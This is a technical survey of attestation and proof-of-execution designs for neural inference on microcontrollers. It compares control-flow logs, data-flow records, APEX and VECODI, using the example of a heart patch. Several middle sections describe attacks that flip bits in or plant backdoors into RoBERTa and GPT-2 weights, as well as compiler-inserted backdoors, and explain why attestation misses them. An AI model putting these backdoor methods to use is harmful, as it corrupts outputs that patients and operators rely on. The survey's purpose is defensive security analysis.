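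On the syringe pump, OAT recorded 488 conditional branches, one computed call and 1,946 returns. The branches take up 61 bytes at one bit each, and the address of the call brings the log to 69 bytes. The log would have been 42,941 bytes if OAT had written out the returns. Across five programs, the log averaged 248 bytes and recording slowed the attested operation by 2.7%. The verifier took 1.89 seconds on average to check a log.

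These results come from a HiKey board with a Cortex-A53, a processor for phones and similar devices. The developers had marked only the operation of interest for recording. *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao, 2025) puts OAT's overhead at 546% when it covers a whole program, but cites no source for this figure.

A full log also compresses well because it is repetitive. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents RESPEC-CFA, which shortens the log as the device writes it. Code on a microcontroller occupies a small range of memory, so many addresses begin with the same two bytes. RESPEC-CFA logs these bytes once and omits them until they change. It then applies a Huffman code, which replaces the most common byte values with the shortest strings of bits.

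Computing a good Huffman code would be a burden for a microcontroller, so the verifier computes it from earlier logs and sends the table with its request. The table takes up 737 to 1,000 bytes on the device. In tests with six sensor and control programs, the method shrank the log by 68.7% to 90.1% with no loss of information. Tyler and colleagues also combined it with SpecCFA, an earlier design that replaces expected sequences of jumps with short symbols. Together, the two methods shrank the log by 91.5% to 99.7%.

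Compression saves more when a run closely resembles earlier ones. It saves little or nothing until the verifier has received a first log, and it gives rare addresses long codes. The logs of an attack may therefore compress worst.

### Records without a hash engine

LO-FAT is the only one of these designs that depends on a hash engine. C-FLAT, OAT and TRACES compute their hashes in software inside the Secure World. Caulfield and colleagues also describe Tiny-CFA (2021), which runs an instrumented program on APEX, a low-cost hardware design for proofs of execution. Tiny-CFA keeps a full log and needs far less circuitry than LO-FAT, but it still requires changing the chip, and the instrumentation still slows the program.

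Another option on some newer processors is pointer authentication, which computes a short keyed code for an address so that the program can later check whether anyone has changed the address. According to *RunPBA* (Cirne, Sousa and colleagues, 2025), only two microcontroller processors had this feature at the time, the Cortex-M85 and the Cortex-M52.

ENOLA uses pointer authentication instead of a hash function. The program computes one chained code for its forward jumps and another for its returns, and keeps both in registers that the compiler reserves for them. The codes never pass through memory, where a memory error could change them. Returns no longer require a switch to the Secure World, because the program can update the chained code for returns itself.

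The Secure World also counts how often each block runs, so the report grows with the number of different blocks, not the length of the run. Armanuzzaman and colleagues tested this on a Cortex-M85 running at 25 MHz. On the Embench benchmarks, a set of programs for small processors, the record averaged 397 bytes, compared with 21,009 for Blast, an earlier design. An RSA encryption program with 5,480 blocks needed 1,192 bytes.

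ENOLA's weak point is running time. The overhead was 1.3% when the syringe pump moved, but between 279% and 432% on the benchmarks, depending on the compiler settings. The benchmarks, which include matrix multiplication, are a better guide to the overhead for a neural network than the slow-moving pump.

Armanuzzaman and colleagues give the probability of a collision, in which two different inputs produce the same chained code, as 2⁻⁶⁰. But Cirne and colleagues point out that on Cortex-M processors the code is always 32 bits long. A random 32-bit code matches with a probability of 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion. An attacker who does not know the key is still unlikely to succeed, and the block counts would have to match as well, but the security margin is much smaller than a 256-bit hash provides.

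RunPBA uses the same processor feature to detect attacks on the device itself. It combines pointer authentication with branch target identification, which allows computed jumps to land only on specially marked instructions. Trusted Firmware-M provides the root of trust, and the device's attestation includes a record of any attempted attack. Cirne and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.1% on the CoreMark-PRO benchmark suite and 4.7% on the BEEBS suite.

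Such checks do not stop every misuse of correct code. Compilers usually place a permitted landing point at the start of every function, so an attacker may be able to call whole functions in the wrong order. Cirne and colleagues consider this difficult in practice, because the attacker must find and take control of a suitable loop in the program. Abera and colleagues had objected more generally that evidence based on local checks shows whether an attack occurred but not which of the many permitted paths the program took.

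| Design | Hardware | Hash or code | Record of the path | Reported run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-FLAT | TrustZone (Raspberry Pi 2) | BLAKE2 in software | Up to 1,527 bytes on the pump | Up to 0.13% of the pump's delivery time |
| LO-FAT | Modified processor | SHA-3 engine | One hash plus loop records | None |
| Tiny-CFA | Small custom circuit (APEX) | No hash engine | Full log | Slower because of instrumentation |
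| OAT | TrustZone (Cortex-A53) | BLAKE2s in software | 248 bytes on average, plus a 32-byte hash | 2.7% on average |
| TRACES | TrustZone-M (Cortex-M33) | SHA-256 in software | 56 to 12,900 bytes | 0.2 to 12.8 ms per run, before sending |
| RESPEC-CFA | TrustZone-M (Cortex-M33) | As in the design it extends | 68.7% to 90.1% smaller than a full log | Extra work for each log entry |
| ENOLA | TrustZone-M and pointer authentication (Cortex-M85) | Pointer authentication codes | 397 bytes on average | 1.3% on the pump, 279% to 432% on benchmarks |
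| RunPBA | TrustZone-M and pointer authentication (Cortex-M85 or M52) | Pointer authentication codes | Attempted attacks | 1.1% and 4.7% on two benchmark suites |

The run-time figures can't be compared directly because the programs and processors differ. The gap between ENOLA's results on the pump and on the benchmarks is larger than most of the differences between designs.

### What the verifier must hold and compute

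Every design that records a path moves the difficult work to the verifier. The verifier needs a reference hash of the instrumented program, the key to check the report and an accurate control-flow graph. For C-FLAT and LO-FAT, it also needs the hashes of the valid paths and loop iterations. For TRACES and OAT, it replays the log and tracks the expected returns. RESPEC-CFA also requires the verifier to restore the full log.

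ENOLA's verifier has a harder task because the report does not list the blocks in order. The verifier has to search for a path that uses each block the reported number of times and produces the reported codes. When a choice leads to a dead end, it goes back and tries another. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of blocks. Armanuzzaman and colleagues argue that real programs rarely leave many choices open. Their tests included the RSA program.

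All these checks depend on the accuracy of the graph. A program may call a function at an address it computes while running, and analysing the code does not always reveal which functions it might call. If the graph leaves out a legitimate jump, the verifier will reject an honest device. Armanuzzaman and colleagues prefer a graph that includes too much, but such a graph can contain paths that the real program would never take, and an attacker might use one of them. Microcontroller programs are usually small enough for an accurate graph, but one is harder to produce for a large inference library.

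### Valid paths with altered data

An attacker can also change a program's behaviour by altering data without redirecting any jump. Abera and colleagues tested this on the syringe pump by changing the variable that holds the quantity. The program followed a permitted path but ran the dispensing loop the wrong number of times. C-FLAT reports the number of iterations, so a verifier that knows the correct dose can detect the change.

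In another test, they altered the table that the program uses to recognise keys on its keypad, so that the pump acted as if someone had pressed a key. The path again showed which key the program had recognised, but the verifier could tell that something was wrong only by knowing that nobody had pressed that key.

The hospital's server usually lacks this kind of information. If malware raises the patch's threshold θ in working memory, the program will take the "normal" branch instead of the "abnormal" one. The recorded path will match the false result, and because both branches are in the graph, the server can't determine which one is correct without the heart trace.

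Some data attacks do not change the path a program takes. Abera and colleagues give the example of a program that sends the contents of a buffer over the network. If an attacker changes the buffer's address to that of a secret key, the program sends the key while executing the same instructions. C-FLAT and LO-FAT both exclude such attacks from their scope.

OAT offers partial protection. When the program writes to a critical variable, the Secure World keeps a copy of the value. When the program next reads the variable, the Secure World compares its value with the copy. The two will differ if a memory error elsewhere has changed the variable. The compiler automatically marks every variable that decides a branch, such as θ, and the variables that influence it as critical. Developers have to mark any others themselves.

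On the Cortex-A53, the Secure World took 11 microseconds to process each write and 2 microseconds to process each read, not counting the time to switch between worlds. These delays are acceptable for a threshold or a dose, but not for the tens of thousands of weights a network reads on every run.

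## What control flow does and does not show about neural inference

A network's weights are data, so an attacker may be able to change them without changing the program's execution path. How much a recorded path shows about inference depends partly on how the device turns a model into instructions.

### An interpreter or fixed code

TensorFlow Lite Micro, the library on the heart patch, is an interpreter that follows the model file. All operations of one type share a function, so a network with several convolution layers calls the same function for each one, with different inputs, settings and weights, as Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain in *NeuroScope*.

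The alternative is to compile the model ahead of time. The compiler then writes the calls into the program in their final order and generates a specialised function for each layer. David and colleagues point out that this mixes the weights and layer sizes into the program, so changing the model requires replacing the whole executable.

Compiled models save memory because they don't need an interpreter. *te-comp* (2026), which presents a compiler that turns a model into C code, puts the interpreter's overhead at 20 to 50 KB of working memory. *Nano-U* (2026), a terrain-recognition system for small robots, also saves memory by using a tool that fixes the network's structure at compile time. But interpreters remain common and can be small. The runtime in *ExecuTorch* (2026) takes up 13 to 26 KB on a Cortex-M33. Interpreters also add little running time. David and colleagues measured an overhead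 of less than 0.1% for a person detector and 3% to 4% for a much smaller speech model.

A compiled model's control-flow graph contains the order of its layers. In an interpreter, the main loop may call any built-in function on each iteration. With five functions and ten layers, 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) call sequences fit the interpreter's graph, and only one belongs to the intended model. To check an interpreted model, the verifier therefore also needs the model's list of operations.

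A log of the ten calls would take only 40 bytes at four bytes per destination, not counting the branches inside each function. But the log would be the same if an attacker swapped two convolution layers of identical size, because both layers use the same function.

### Different weights, same path

In a plain feed-forward network, the data pass through each layer once. A fully connected layer with *m* inputs and *n* outputs performs *m* × *n* multiplications, whatever the weights are. Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) found in *Privado* that matrix multiplication and convolution in Torch, a machine learning library, do the same operations for all values. Convolution accounts for over 90% of the computation in many modern networks. The number of loop iterations depends on the layer sizes, which TensorFlow Lite Micro fixes when it loads the model.

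For example, suppose a single neuron has inputs *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1 and computes *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The patch sends *y* to the hospital's server, which treats a positive number as an abnormal heartbeat.

| Step | Sum with intended weights (1, −1) | Sum with altered weights (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sum to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply *x*₁ by *w*₁ and add the result | 2 | −2 |
| Go back to the start of the loop | 2 | −2 |
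| Multiply *x*₂ by *w*₂ and add the result | 1 | −1 |
| Leave the loop and send the sum | 1 | −1 |

The processor executes the same instructions in the same order in both cases, so the control-flow records are identical, even though the server interprets the first result as "abnormal" and the second as "normal".

Most networks also apply an activation function to each neuron's output. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and a compiler may implement it as a branch. The program would then skip this step when it uses the intended weights and perform it when it uses the altered ones, but both paths are valid. If the inputs were instead *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 2, the intended weights would give −1 and the altered weights 1, so the program would perform the step with the intended weights and skip it with the altered ones. A verifier that does not know the input cannot tell from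 either path which weights the neuron used.

These branches do carry information about the input. Grover and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the branches in a network's final ReLU layers. It guessed the network's answers for encrypted images with 97% accuracy on handwritten digits and 71% on small colour photographs. A verifier with the input and the correct weights could work out which branches to expect and compare them with the control-flow trace. However, it would have to run the network itself, and the hospital's server does not have the heart trace to use as input. Sending the branches to the server could also reveal some of the private data that local processing is meant to protect.

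To stop this leak, Grover and colleagues replaced the branches with conditional moves, instructions that select a value without changing the path. The result is what *TENNOR* (2026) calls an oblivious computation, in which neither the branches nor the memory addresses depend on secret data. This protects the patient, but it also removes all evidence about the weights from the trace.

Some libraries save time by skipping multiplications by zero. The control-flow path then depends on which weights are zero, but not on the values of the other weights.

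### Networks that choose their own path

A trace is more informative for networks in which the data determine how much computation takes place or which part of the network performs it.

A network with early exits has small additional classifiers between its layers. If one classifier is confident enough, the program skips the remaining layers. The trace shows which exit the program took. If an attacker lowers the confidence threshold so that every run stops at the first exit, a verifier with many traces might notice that the later layers never run. A single trace would not be enough, because an easy input can legitimately take the same path.

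A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The trace shows how many tokens the model generated. The verifier can therefore detect malware that shortens or extends the answer afterwards, but not malware that replaces some tokens with others. Altered weights may change the length of the answer, but any length up to the limit is valid.

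In a mixture-of-experts network, a small layer called the router sends each token to a few of several blocks called experts. If the router picks two of eight experts, there are 28 possible pairs. When each expert has its own compiled function, a control-flow trace shows which pair ran. In an interpreter, all the experts may use the same matrix function. The router's choice then changes only the address from which that function reads its weights, and the trace does not record that address.

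A verifier with the input and the correct weights could check whether the exit, length or experts were right, but it would miss any alteration that changed the answer without changing any of these choices.

### How few bits an attacker needs to change

In *TrustSeed*, Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested how badly a few changed bits can damage a language model. They used RoBERTa to classify sentences as positive or negative, and GPT-2 Medium to predict text. With 30 samples, they calculated each weight's gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the model's error. They ranked the weights by importance, multiplying each weight by its gradient, and then flipped the most significant bit of the highest-ranked weights.

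Three flipped bits cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 94% to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing between two equally common classes. One flipped bit made GPT-2 Medium useless, raising its perplexity from 37.70 to 7.32 × 10⁴⁴. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. At 37.70, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 38 equally likely tokens.

Alsharkawy and colleagues chose which bits to flip by importance, so these results show what a well-informed attacker can do. Random errors would usually do less damage. An attacker might flip bits by writing to memory or by inducing hardware faults, for example with Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses memory cells to disturb neighbouring ones.

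Other changes to the weights are harder to notice. Alsharkawy and colleagues also planted backdoors, which make a model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger. In one test, they changed 2% of the weights of GPT-2 XL, a larger model. The backdoor worked on every input with the trigger, and accuracy on normal inputs did not fall.

They argue that control-flow attestation misses all these attacks because the attacker changes only the weights and leaves the inference path intact. They did not test this with a control-flow scheme, but it follows from how these networks compute. RoBERTa puts every sentence through the same layers. The damaged GPT-2 might generate text of a different length, but its path would still be valid.

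### Recording the data as well

Ammar and colleagues note that some schemes use data-flow attestation, which adds a program's data inputs to the evidence so that the verifier can also detect altered values. *DIALED* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2021) is a version for the MSP430, the small microcontroller that VRASED also uses. It adds a record of data to Tiny-CFA's control-flow log.

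DIALED logs the program's arguments and every value the program reads from outside its current stack, the area of memory that holds its local variables. The verifier then reruns the program with these values and checks each step. DIALED needs no more hardware than Tiny-CFA, which adds 302 lookup tables (16%) and 44 registers (6%) to the unmodified chip. In tests with a syringe pump, a fire sensor and a distance sensor, DIALED increased code size and run time by 1% to 20% compared with Tiny-CFA.

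These programs read few inputs, whereas a neural network reads its weights constantly. The weights are outside the stack, so DIALED would log each one every time the program read it. Consider a small convolution layer with 3 × 3 filters, eight input channels and eight output channels. It has

3 × 3 × 8 × 8 = 576 weights.

If the output is 32 × 32 positions, a straightforward program reads all the weights 1,024 times, which makes 589,824 reads. At one byte per read, the log would be about 590 KB. The program also reads an intermediate result for each multiplication, and these are usually outside the stack too, which brings the log to about 1.2 MB. The chips that DIALED targets have 4 to 16 KB of working memory. Sending the log over the serial link that Caulfield and colleagues used for TRACES would take about 13 seconds. Optimised code would read some values less often by keeping them in registers,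 but the log would still be far too large.

Nearly half of this log consists of the same 576 weights, which the verifier already has. Hashing them once, together with the program, takes much less work than logging them. A modified DIALED could then skip reads from the hashed region and log only the sensor data, from which the verifier could recompute the intermediate results. For the heart patch, though, this would require sending the patient's heart trace to the server, which could then run the network itself.

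Dedicated hardware can record data without slowing the program down. *LiteHAX*, by Dessouky, Abera and colleagues (2018), tracks control-flow and data-flow events on a RISC-V chip and reports them to the verifier. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues put its circuitry at 1,596 lookup tables and 2,128 registers, about five times as many lookup tables and fifty times as many registers as DIALED needs. Dedicated hardware also does not reduce the amount of data. A log of addresses would be easier to compress, but it would not reveal an altered weight, because the program reads from the same address whatever is stored there.

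Geden and Rasmussen, in *Hardware-assisted Remote Runtime Attestation for Critical Embedded Systems*, object that LiteHAX needs a continuous connection to the verifier. They propose a separate security module that monitors the processor's memory bus. The module computes a short digest of an array's values when the program writes the array, and another when the program reads it. If the two digests differ, the module reports an attack.

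For weights, this approach would have the advantage of checking the values that inference actually reads. However, the program must read the same number of elements as it wrote, in the same order. A simple fully connected layer could meet this condition, but a convolution layer reads its weights repeatedly, and optimised code may change the order. The module would also miss any reads from a cache inside the processor.

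### Correct weights in an altered program

A device with the right weights can still compute the wrong result. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor that does not depend on the weights. The compiled model contains extra operations that check the input for a trigger and change the output if they find it. The backdoor worked on every input that contained the trigger and had no effect on other inputs. The trigger for images was so specific that ordinary testing would almost certainly never produce it.

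The manufacturer need not be complicit. Clifford and colleagues describe a developer who downloads a precompiled model, another who installs a compiler without checking it, and a compiler project that accepts malicious code from a contributor.

A hash of the weights would not detect such a backdoor. Control-flow attestation might also miss it. The extra operations appear in the trace, but the manufacturer may have derived the control-flow graph from the compromised program. The verifier needs an independent source for the expected operations, such as a second build with a different compiler. Clifford and colleagues conclude that developers need to establish the origin of every part of the process, including the training data, the architecture, the compiler and the hardware specification.

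Their review of earlier attacks also covers backdoors in a network's architecture, which can survive retraining, and attacks on the compiled program and the runtime. If someone edits the graph in the model file after release, a hash of the whole file will reveal the change. A trace will reveal it only if the edit affects the path, for example by removing a layer. Changing the scale factor that converts a layer's integers to real values would alter the output but not the path.

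Even an uncompromised compiler can change a model's answer, because rounding errors depend on how the compiler arranges the arithmetic. According to *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), a tiny deviation can change the prediction if the two highest scores are nearly equal. With scores of 4.0001 and 4.0000, a shift of 0.0002 is enough. A verifier should therefore identify the compiled program as well as the weights. If it reruns the model on different hardware, it should also expect an uncompromised device to produce a different answer occasionally.

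### What to measure together

The table compares three kinds of evidence for a device that uses an interpreter, assuming the verifier has the model's list of operations.

| Change | Hash of the stored model file | Hash of the program | Control-flow trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different weights in the model file | Mismatch | Match | Valid path |
| Layer removed from the model file | Mismatch | Match | Missing call |
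| Different code for an operation | Match | Mismatch | May or may not change |
| Overwritten return address that skips a layer | Match | Match | Invalid path |
| Changed address that makes inference read other weights | Match | Match | Valid path |
| Compiler backdoor present before release | Match | Match | Valid path |

The verifier needs to check the model's weights, graph and layer settings. It also needs to check the interpreter, the operation functions and the code that prepares the input and interprets the output, including any decision threshold. For a compiled model, one hash of the executable can cover all of these. If an interpreter runs the model, the root of trust should sign the hashes of the program and the model file in one report with one nonce. Otherwise, an attacker might combine an old report about the model with a new one about the program.

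The fifth row requires evidence about the address from which inference reads its weights, and the sixth requires a trustworthy build. A trace is most useful against the fourth, in which an attacker diverts an otherwise intact program. If a device has the resources for only one kind of evidence, hashing the program and the model is better than recording a trace, because a trace shows almost nothing about the weights and its meaning depends on the code that produced it.

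## Binding an inference result to a model on a microcontroller

Malware on the heart patch could leave the program and the model intact, pass every memory check and report "normal" without running the model.

SMART, the older attestation design for small chips, was an early attempt to close this gap. Its attestation program measures a function and then jumps to the function's first instruction. *APEX* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2020) points out that this shows only that the function started. Malware could interrupt it and never let it resume, or change its output afterwards. In APEX, the device runs the function first and then measures it, and a small circuit records whether anything interfered in between.

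### A one-bit record of an undisturbed run

APEX builds on VRASED, which hashes memory using a key stored in ROM. It adds a second circuit that monitors the program counter, memory writes, DMA activity, interrupts and resets. This circuit controls a bit called EXEC, which software can read but not change. If the heart patch used APEX, an exchange would go as follows.

1. The server sends a nonce and the boundaries of two memory ranges. One holds the function to run, and the other is where the function will write its output.
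2. The patch's ordinary software copies these values to a reserved area and jumps to the function's first instruction. At that moment, the circuit sets EXEC to 1.
3. The function reads the sensor, computes the result and writes it to the output range.
4. VRASED's attestation program computes a keyed hash over the function, the output and the reserved area, which includes EXEC.
5. The server computes the same hash from its own copy of the function, the output it received and an EXEC value of 1. It accepts the output if the two hashes match.

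The proof is HMAC(KDF(*K*, *n*), *E*, *O*, *D*), where *K* is the secret key, *n* the nonce, *E* the function's code and *O* its output. *D* is the reserved area, which holds the nonce, the boundaries and EXEC.

The circuit sets EXEC back to 0 in any of these cases:

- Execution enters the function anywhere but its first instruction, or leaves it anywhere but its last.
- An interrupt arrives or DMA is active while the function runs.
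- Anything changes the function's code before the hash is complete.
- Anything other than the function writes to the output range.
- Anything changes the nonce or the boundaries.
- The chip resets.

Only a new run from the first instruction can set the bit to 1 again. VRASED resets the chip when software breaks one of its rules, but breaking one of APEX's rules only invalidates the proof. The patch could therefore abandon an inference to deal with something urgent, and the server would ask for another run.

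Writing a new nonce clears EXEC, so the function must run after the server's request arrives. Without this rule, malware could run the function while the patient's heartbeat was normal, wait for the server's next request, and then compute the hash with the new nonce.

### Why one proof covers code, input and output

A single hash must cover both the code and its output. If it covered only the code, malware could replace the output after a genuine run, and a hash of the output alone would not show which program produced it. Two separate signed reports would not help, because an attacker could pair a report about the right code with an output from different code. The code must also stay unchanged until the hash is complete. Otherwise, malware could run its own function in the same memory range and restore the genuine one just before the measurement.

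The proof covers the input indirectly, because the function reads the sensor itself. Software on these chips reads the sensor's pins at fixed memory addresses, so the instructions the server checks also determine where the input comes from. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues demonstrated this with a fire sensor. One function read the temperature and humidity, and another sounded a buzzer for two seconds, so a fire department could check both the reading and the alarm. Adapting the existing program took about 30 extra lines of code. Most of these replaced calls to shared routines, because a jump to code outside the function's range would void the proof.

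To apply APEX to a neural network, a developer could place the weights in the same memory range as the function. The circuit would then detect any change to them from the first instruction until the end of the hash, so the hashed weights would be the ones used for inference. The function would also have to initialise its own variables, including the address of the weights, because malware can leave false values in working memory before the run.

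*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, reports that APEX needs 12% more lookup tables and 2% more registers than VRASED alone. APEX does not slow the function down, because the circuit works alongside the processor. Hashing takes as long as in VRASED, about 900 milliseconds for 8 KB. A model checker took about three minutes to verify the combined design.

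APEX requires a change to the chip, and the MSP430 it extends is too small for the 76.375 KB image classifier that Kiri and colleagues used. They designed VECODI to produce similar proofs on off-the-shelf microcontrollers.

### Why neither World suits inference code

The TrustZone-M board has 192 KB of RAM in the Normal World and 64 KB in the Secure World. The classifier fits in the Normal World, but malware there could alter the weights, replace the output or copy the model.

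The Secure World has too little memory to run inference. Even if it had enough, the inference code would run with the same privileges as the code that protects the keys, so a flaw in a sensor driver or a convolution routine could expose the signing key. The Secure World's code would also need updating whenever the developer changed the sensor or the inference library.

Some earlier designs keep a few secret layers of the network in the Secure World and run the rest outside it. The Secure World still needs the inference library, and switching between worlds takes time. These designs also aim to prevent theft rather than to prove what ran.

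Kiri and colleagues therefore created a third environment, which they call SHANGRI-LA. Its code and data are in Normal World memory, but the Secure World uses the security attribution unit (SAU) to control when other software can reach them. The SAU holds a list of memory regions open to ordinary software, and any address outside these regions is Secure. To protect the secret weights, the Secure World replaces the single region for ordinary RAM with two smaller ones separated by a gap. It creates a similar gap in flash for the code and the public weights.

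The Secure World has to open the gap again before inference. STMicroelectronics' *Introduction to Arm TrustZone features on STM32L5, STM32U5, and STM32U3 MCUs* (2025) explains that a processor executing code from Secure memory is in the Secure state, so the inference code would otherwise gain access to the keys. The Secure World disables interrupts before it opens the gap, and the chip has only one core, so no other software can run until the inference function returns control.

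### From Provision to Destroy

VECODI has five operations. In this example, the patch's manufacturer owns the model, and the hospital's server both requests and verifies results.

1. **Provision.** The manufacturer installs the inference code and the model in Normal World memory, with any secret layers encrypted. The Secure World stores a hash of this package, the address where execution must start, the decryption key and the manufacturer's public key.
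2. **Authorize.** The manufacturer signs a permission that contains the hospital's public key and a maximum number of runs. The Secure World checks the signature and stores the permission. The limit makes it harder to reconstruct the model from a large number of answers.
3. **Create.** The Secure World hashes the installed package and compares the result with the stored hash. If they match, it closes the package off from ordinary software and decrypts the secret layers into protected RAM.
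4. **Execute.** The server sends a signed request with a counter higher than the last one used. The Secure World checks the request, disables interrupts, reserves temporary memory, opens the package and calls the function. When the function returns, the Secure World erases the temporary memory, closes the package, updates the counter and enables interrupts again. It then signs the result if the server asked for a proof.
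5. **Destroy.** The Secure World erases the secret layers and returns the memory to ordinary software.

The device can repeat Execute many times between Create and Destroy. It does not need to hash the weights before every run, because ordinary software cannot change them while the package is closed.

### What the device signs

After a run, the Secure World computes

*T* = Sign(*k*, *F* ‖ *u* ‖ *d* ‖ *p* ‖ *y* ‖ *o*),

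where *k* is the device's secret key. The signature covers six items:

| Item | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | Code for reading the sensor and running the network | A result from a different program |
| *u* | Counter from the request | Reuse of an earlier result |
| *d* | Identifier of the model | A result from a different model |
| *p* | Input parameters, such as preprocessing settings | Undetected changes to those settings |
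| *y* | Output | A replaced answer |
| *o* | Owner's public key | A model from a different owner |

The proof does not include the heart trace, so the trace stays private. The function reads it from the sensor, passes it directly to the network and keeps it in temporary memory, which the Secure World then erases. Because the signature does not contain even a hash of the trace, the proof could not show whether a recording the patient later gave the hospital was the one the network had classified.

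The function must also configure the sensor, because malware could change the settings before the run. Kiri and colleagues make the model's owner responsible for this. Even with the right settings, the proof covers only the path from the chip's interface to the output. In their camera demonstration, the images arrived over a serial connection, and a verifier could not tell from the signature whether someone had replaced the camera with a laptop that sent old pictures.

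The counter works like a nonce if the hospital's server both issues the request and checks the result, because the device cannot produce a proof for counter 42 before the server has signed a request with that number. It is harder for a separate verifier, such as an insurer, to tell whether a result is recent, because whoever made the request could keep a valid result and present it weeks later. Kiri and colleagues suggest that the verifier obtain the current counter from a trusted source such as the model's owner, but do not specify how the owner would learn which requests the device had completed. In APEX, by contrast, every proof contains a nonce from the verifier.

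### What the 0.07% overhead leaves out

Kiri and colleagues ran their classifier, a small ResNet, 100 times on the board's Cortex-M33. A run took 1,161.76 milliseconds on average with VECODI and 1,160.93 milliseconds with the baseline, a difference of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%. They had intended to compare VECODI with inference in the Secure World, but the model did not fit there, so they ran the baseline in the Normal World.

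These times do not include the signature, which takes another 230.38 milliseconds, about a fifth of the inference time. Kiri and colleagues argue that this delay is not specific to VECODI, because the baseline would also have to sign its output. That is fair when comparing two ways of authenticating a result, but a manufacturer whose patch currently sends unsigned results would notice the full delay.

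| Operation | Time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | 457.03 ms | Once per permission |
| Create | 76.57 ms | Once per session |
| Execute, without signing | 1,161.76 ms | Every run |
| Signing | 230.38 ms | Every proof |
| Destroy | 2.64 ms | Once per session |

Cryptography may take up an even larger share of the time. Authorize takes 457 milliseconds, and its only demanding step is checking one signature. Execute checks the same kind of signature before every run, but Kiri and colleagues do not report the time for that check separately. If their figure for Execute includes the check, the network itself takes only about 700 milliseconds, and checking the request and signing the result together take nearly as long.

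A message authentication code would be much faster, but any verifier with the shared key could forge results, so verifiers that distrust each other could not share a device. Kiri and colleagues suggest that the model's owner could check proofs on everyone's behalf.

The function could also classify several inputs in one run and produce a single proof for all of them. With ten inputs, signing would take about 23 milliseconds per result. However, the first result would have to wait for the last, and interrupts would stay off for the whole batch.

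The timed test read its image from flash, so it excluded the time to acquire an input. When the images came from the camera, ten runs averaged 1,428.42 milliseconds with VECODI and 1,427.57 milliseconds without it. The added time was again less than a millisecond.

VECODI also adds little code to the Secure World. Its four run-time operations take 1,523 lines, while the baseline takes 34,865, most of them in the inference library. The VECODI count doesn't include Trusted Firmware-M, the firmware whose cryptographic services it uses, or Provision, which Kiri and colleagues carried out by hand.

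The reduction protects the keys from flaws in the inference code, but examining only 1,523 lines is not enough for a verifier to trust a result. The inference code is still part of the trusted computing base for this purpose, because a flaw in it could make the result wrong.

### Conditions for a valid result

An attacker could use a crafted image or input parameter to exploit a memory error in the inference function, redirect the function and write any output, and the Secure World would sign it. Disabling interrupts does not prevent this, because the attack happens inside the permitted code. Kiri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a correct inference then, although the Secure World remains protected. APEX has the same limitation, which is why *Tiny-CFA* (2020) adds a control-flow log to it.

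The function must also contain all the code it uses. APEX enforces this by voiding the proof if execution leaves the measured range early. VECODI lets protected code call ordinary code in the Normal World, which saves memory, but the signature does not cover that ordinary code, and malware may have changed it. Kiri and colleagues' inference protocol avoids this problem by packaging the sensor driver, inference library and connecting code together. A developer who replaced part of this package with a shared routine would weaken the proof without causing an error.

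DMA is a more serious problem. According to STMicroelectronics, the SAU's settings apply only to the CPU. DMA controllers reach memory through separate gates, which also have Secure and Non-Secure settings. While the package is closed, these gates can block DMA as well. But the inference function runs as Non-Secure code, and the gates block Non-Secure access to Secure memory, so they must be open during inference. A Non-Secure DMA channel can then pass through them too. On these chips, all DMA channels are Non-Secure by default.

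Malware could set up a delayed DMA transfer, call Execute and let the transfer overwrite an intermediate result or the output before the Secure World signs it. Kiri and colleagues assume that the chip has a controller for DMA permissions, but their security argument covers DMA only while the package is closed. In their tests, the board blocked attempts to read protected RAM, write to protected flash, replay a request, exceed the limit and substitute a different model identifier, but none of these attempts used DMA during inference. Execute could close this gap by stopping every DMA channel before it opens the package, or by making the channels Secure until the run ends. It would also have to control the SD card interface, which can access memory independently on this chip.

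The published algorithm may have another gap in Create, which hashes the package before blocking ordinary software from accessing it. Interrupts are off only during Execute, so malware could change the package between these two steps unless the implementation prevents interference in some other way. Blocking access before hashing the package would be safer.

Because Execute bans interrupts, the heart patch could not respond to a timer or radio signal for roughly the length of a heartbeat while running a network as slow as the test classifier. If the function also recorded the trace, it would have to keep checking the sensor throughout the recording. Kiri and colleagues suggest adding a proof that tolerates interrupts. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) develops this approach for real-time devices.

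VECODI also assumes that the Secure World has no flaws and that nobody attacks the chip physically. If these assumptions hold and DMA is controlled, its proof supports all four claims implied by "normal", from the stored weights to the reported output.

### What an NPU would add

The prototype does all its arithmetic on the CPU. Kiri and colleagues note that ordinary software usually manages the small NPUs on microcontrollers, and they give this as one reason for keeping inference in the Normal World. However, an NPU would invalidate part of their security argument, because it accesses memory and executes commands while the CPU does other work.

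According to the technical manual for Arm's Ethos-U55 NPU (2021), a compiler turns the network into a list of commands ahead of time. At run time, a driver on the CPU writes the addresses of the commands, weights and working memory to the NPU's registers. The NPU then fetches the commands and weights through its own DMA controller, writes the results to memory and sends an interrupt when it finishes.

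The measured package would have to include the command list, the driver, and the weights and scale factors in the form the NPU reads. A hash of the original model file would not be enough, because the compiler rearranges the weights. The measured function would also have to set every address register itself, or malware could point the NPU to different weights.

Before each run, the function would need to reset the NPU in case malware had left a job running. A reset clears all the Ethos-U55's registers and internal memory. Because interrupts are off, the function would have to poll the NPU's status until the run finished.

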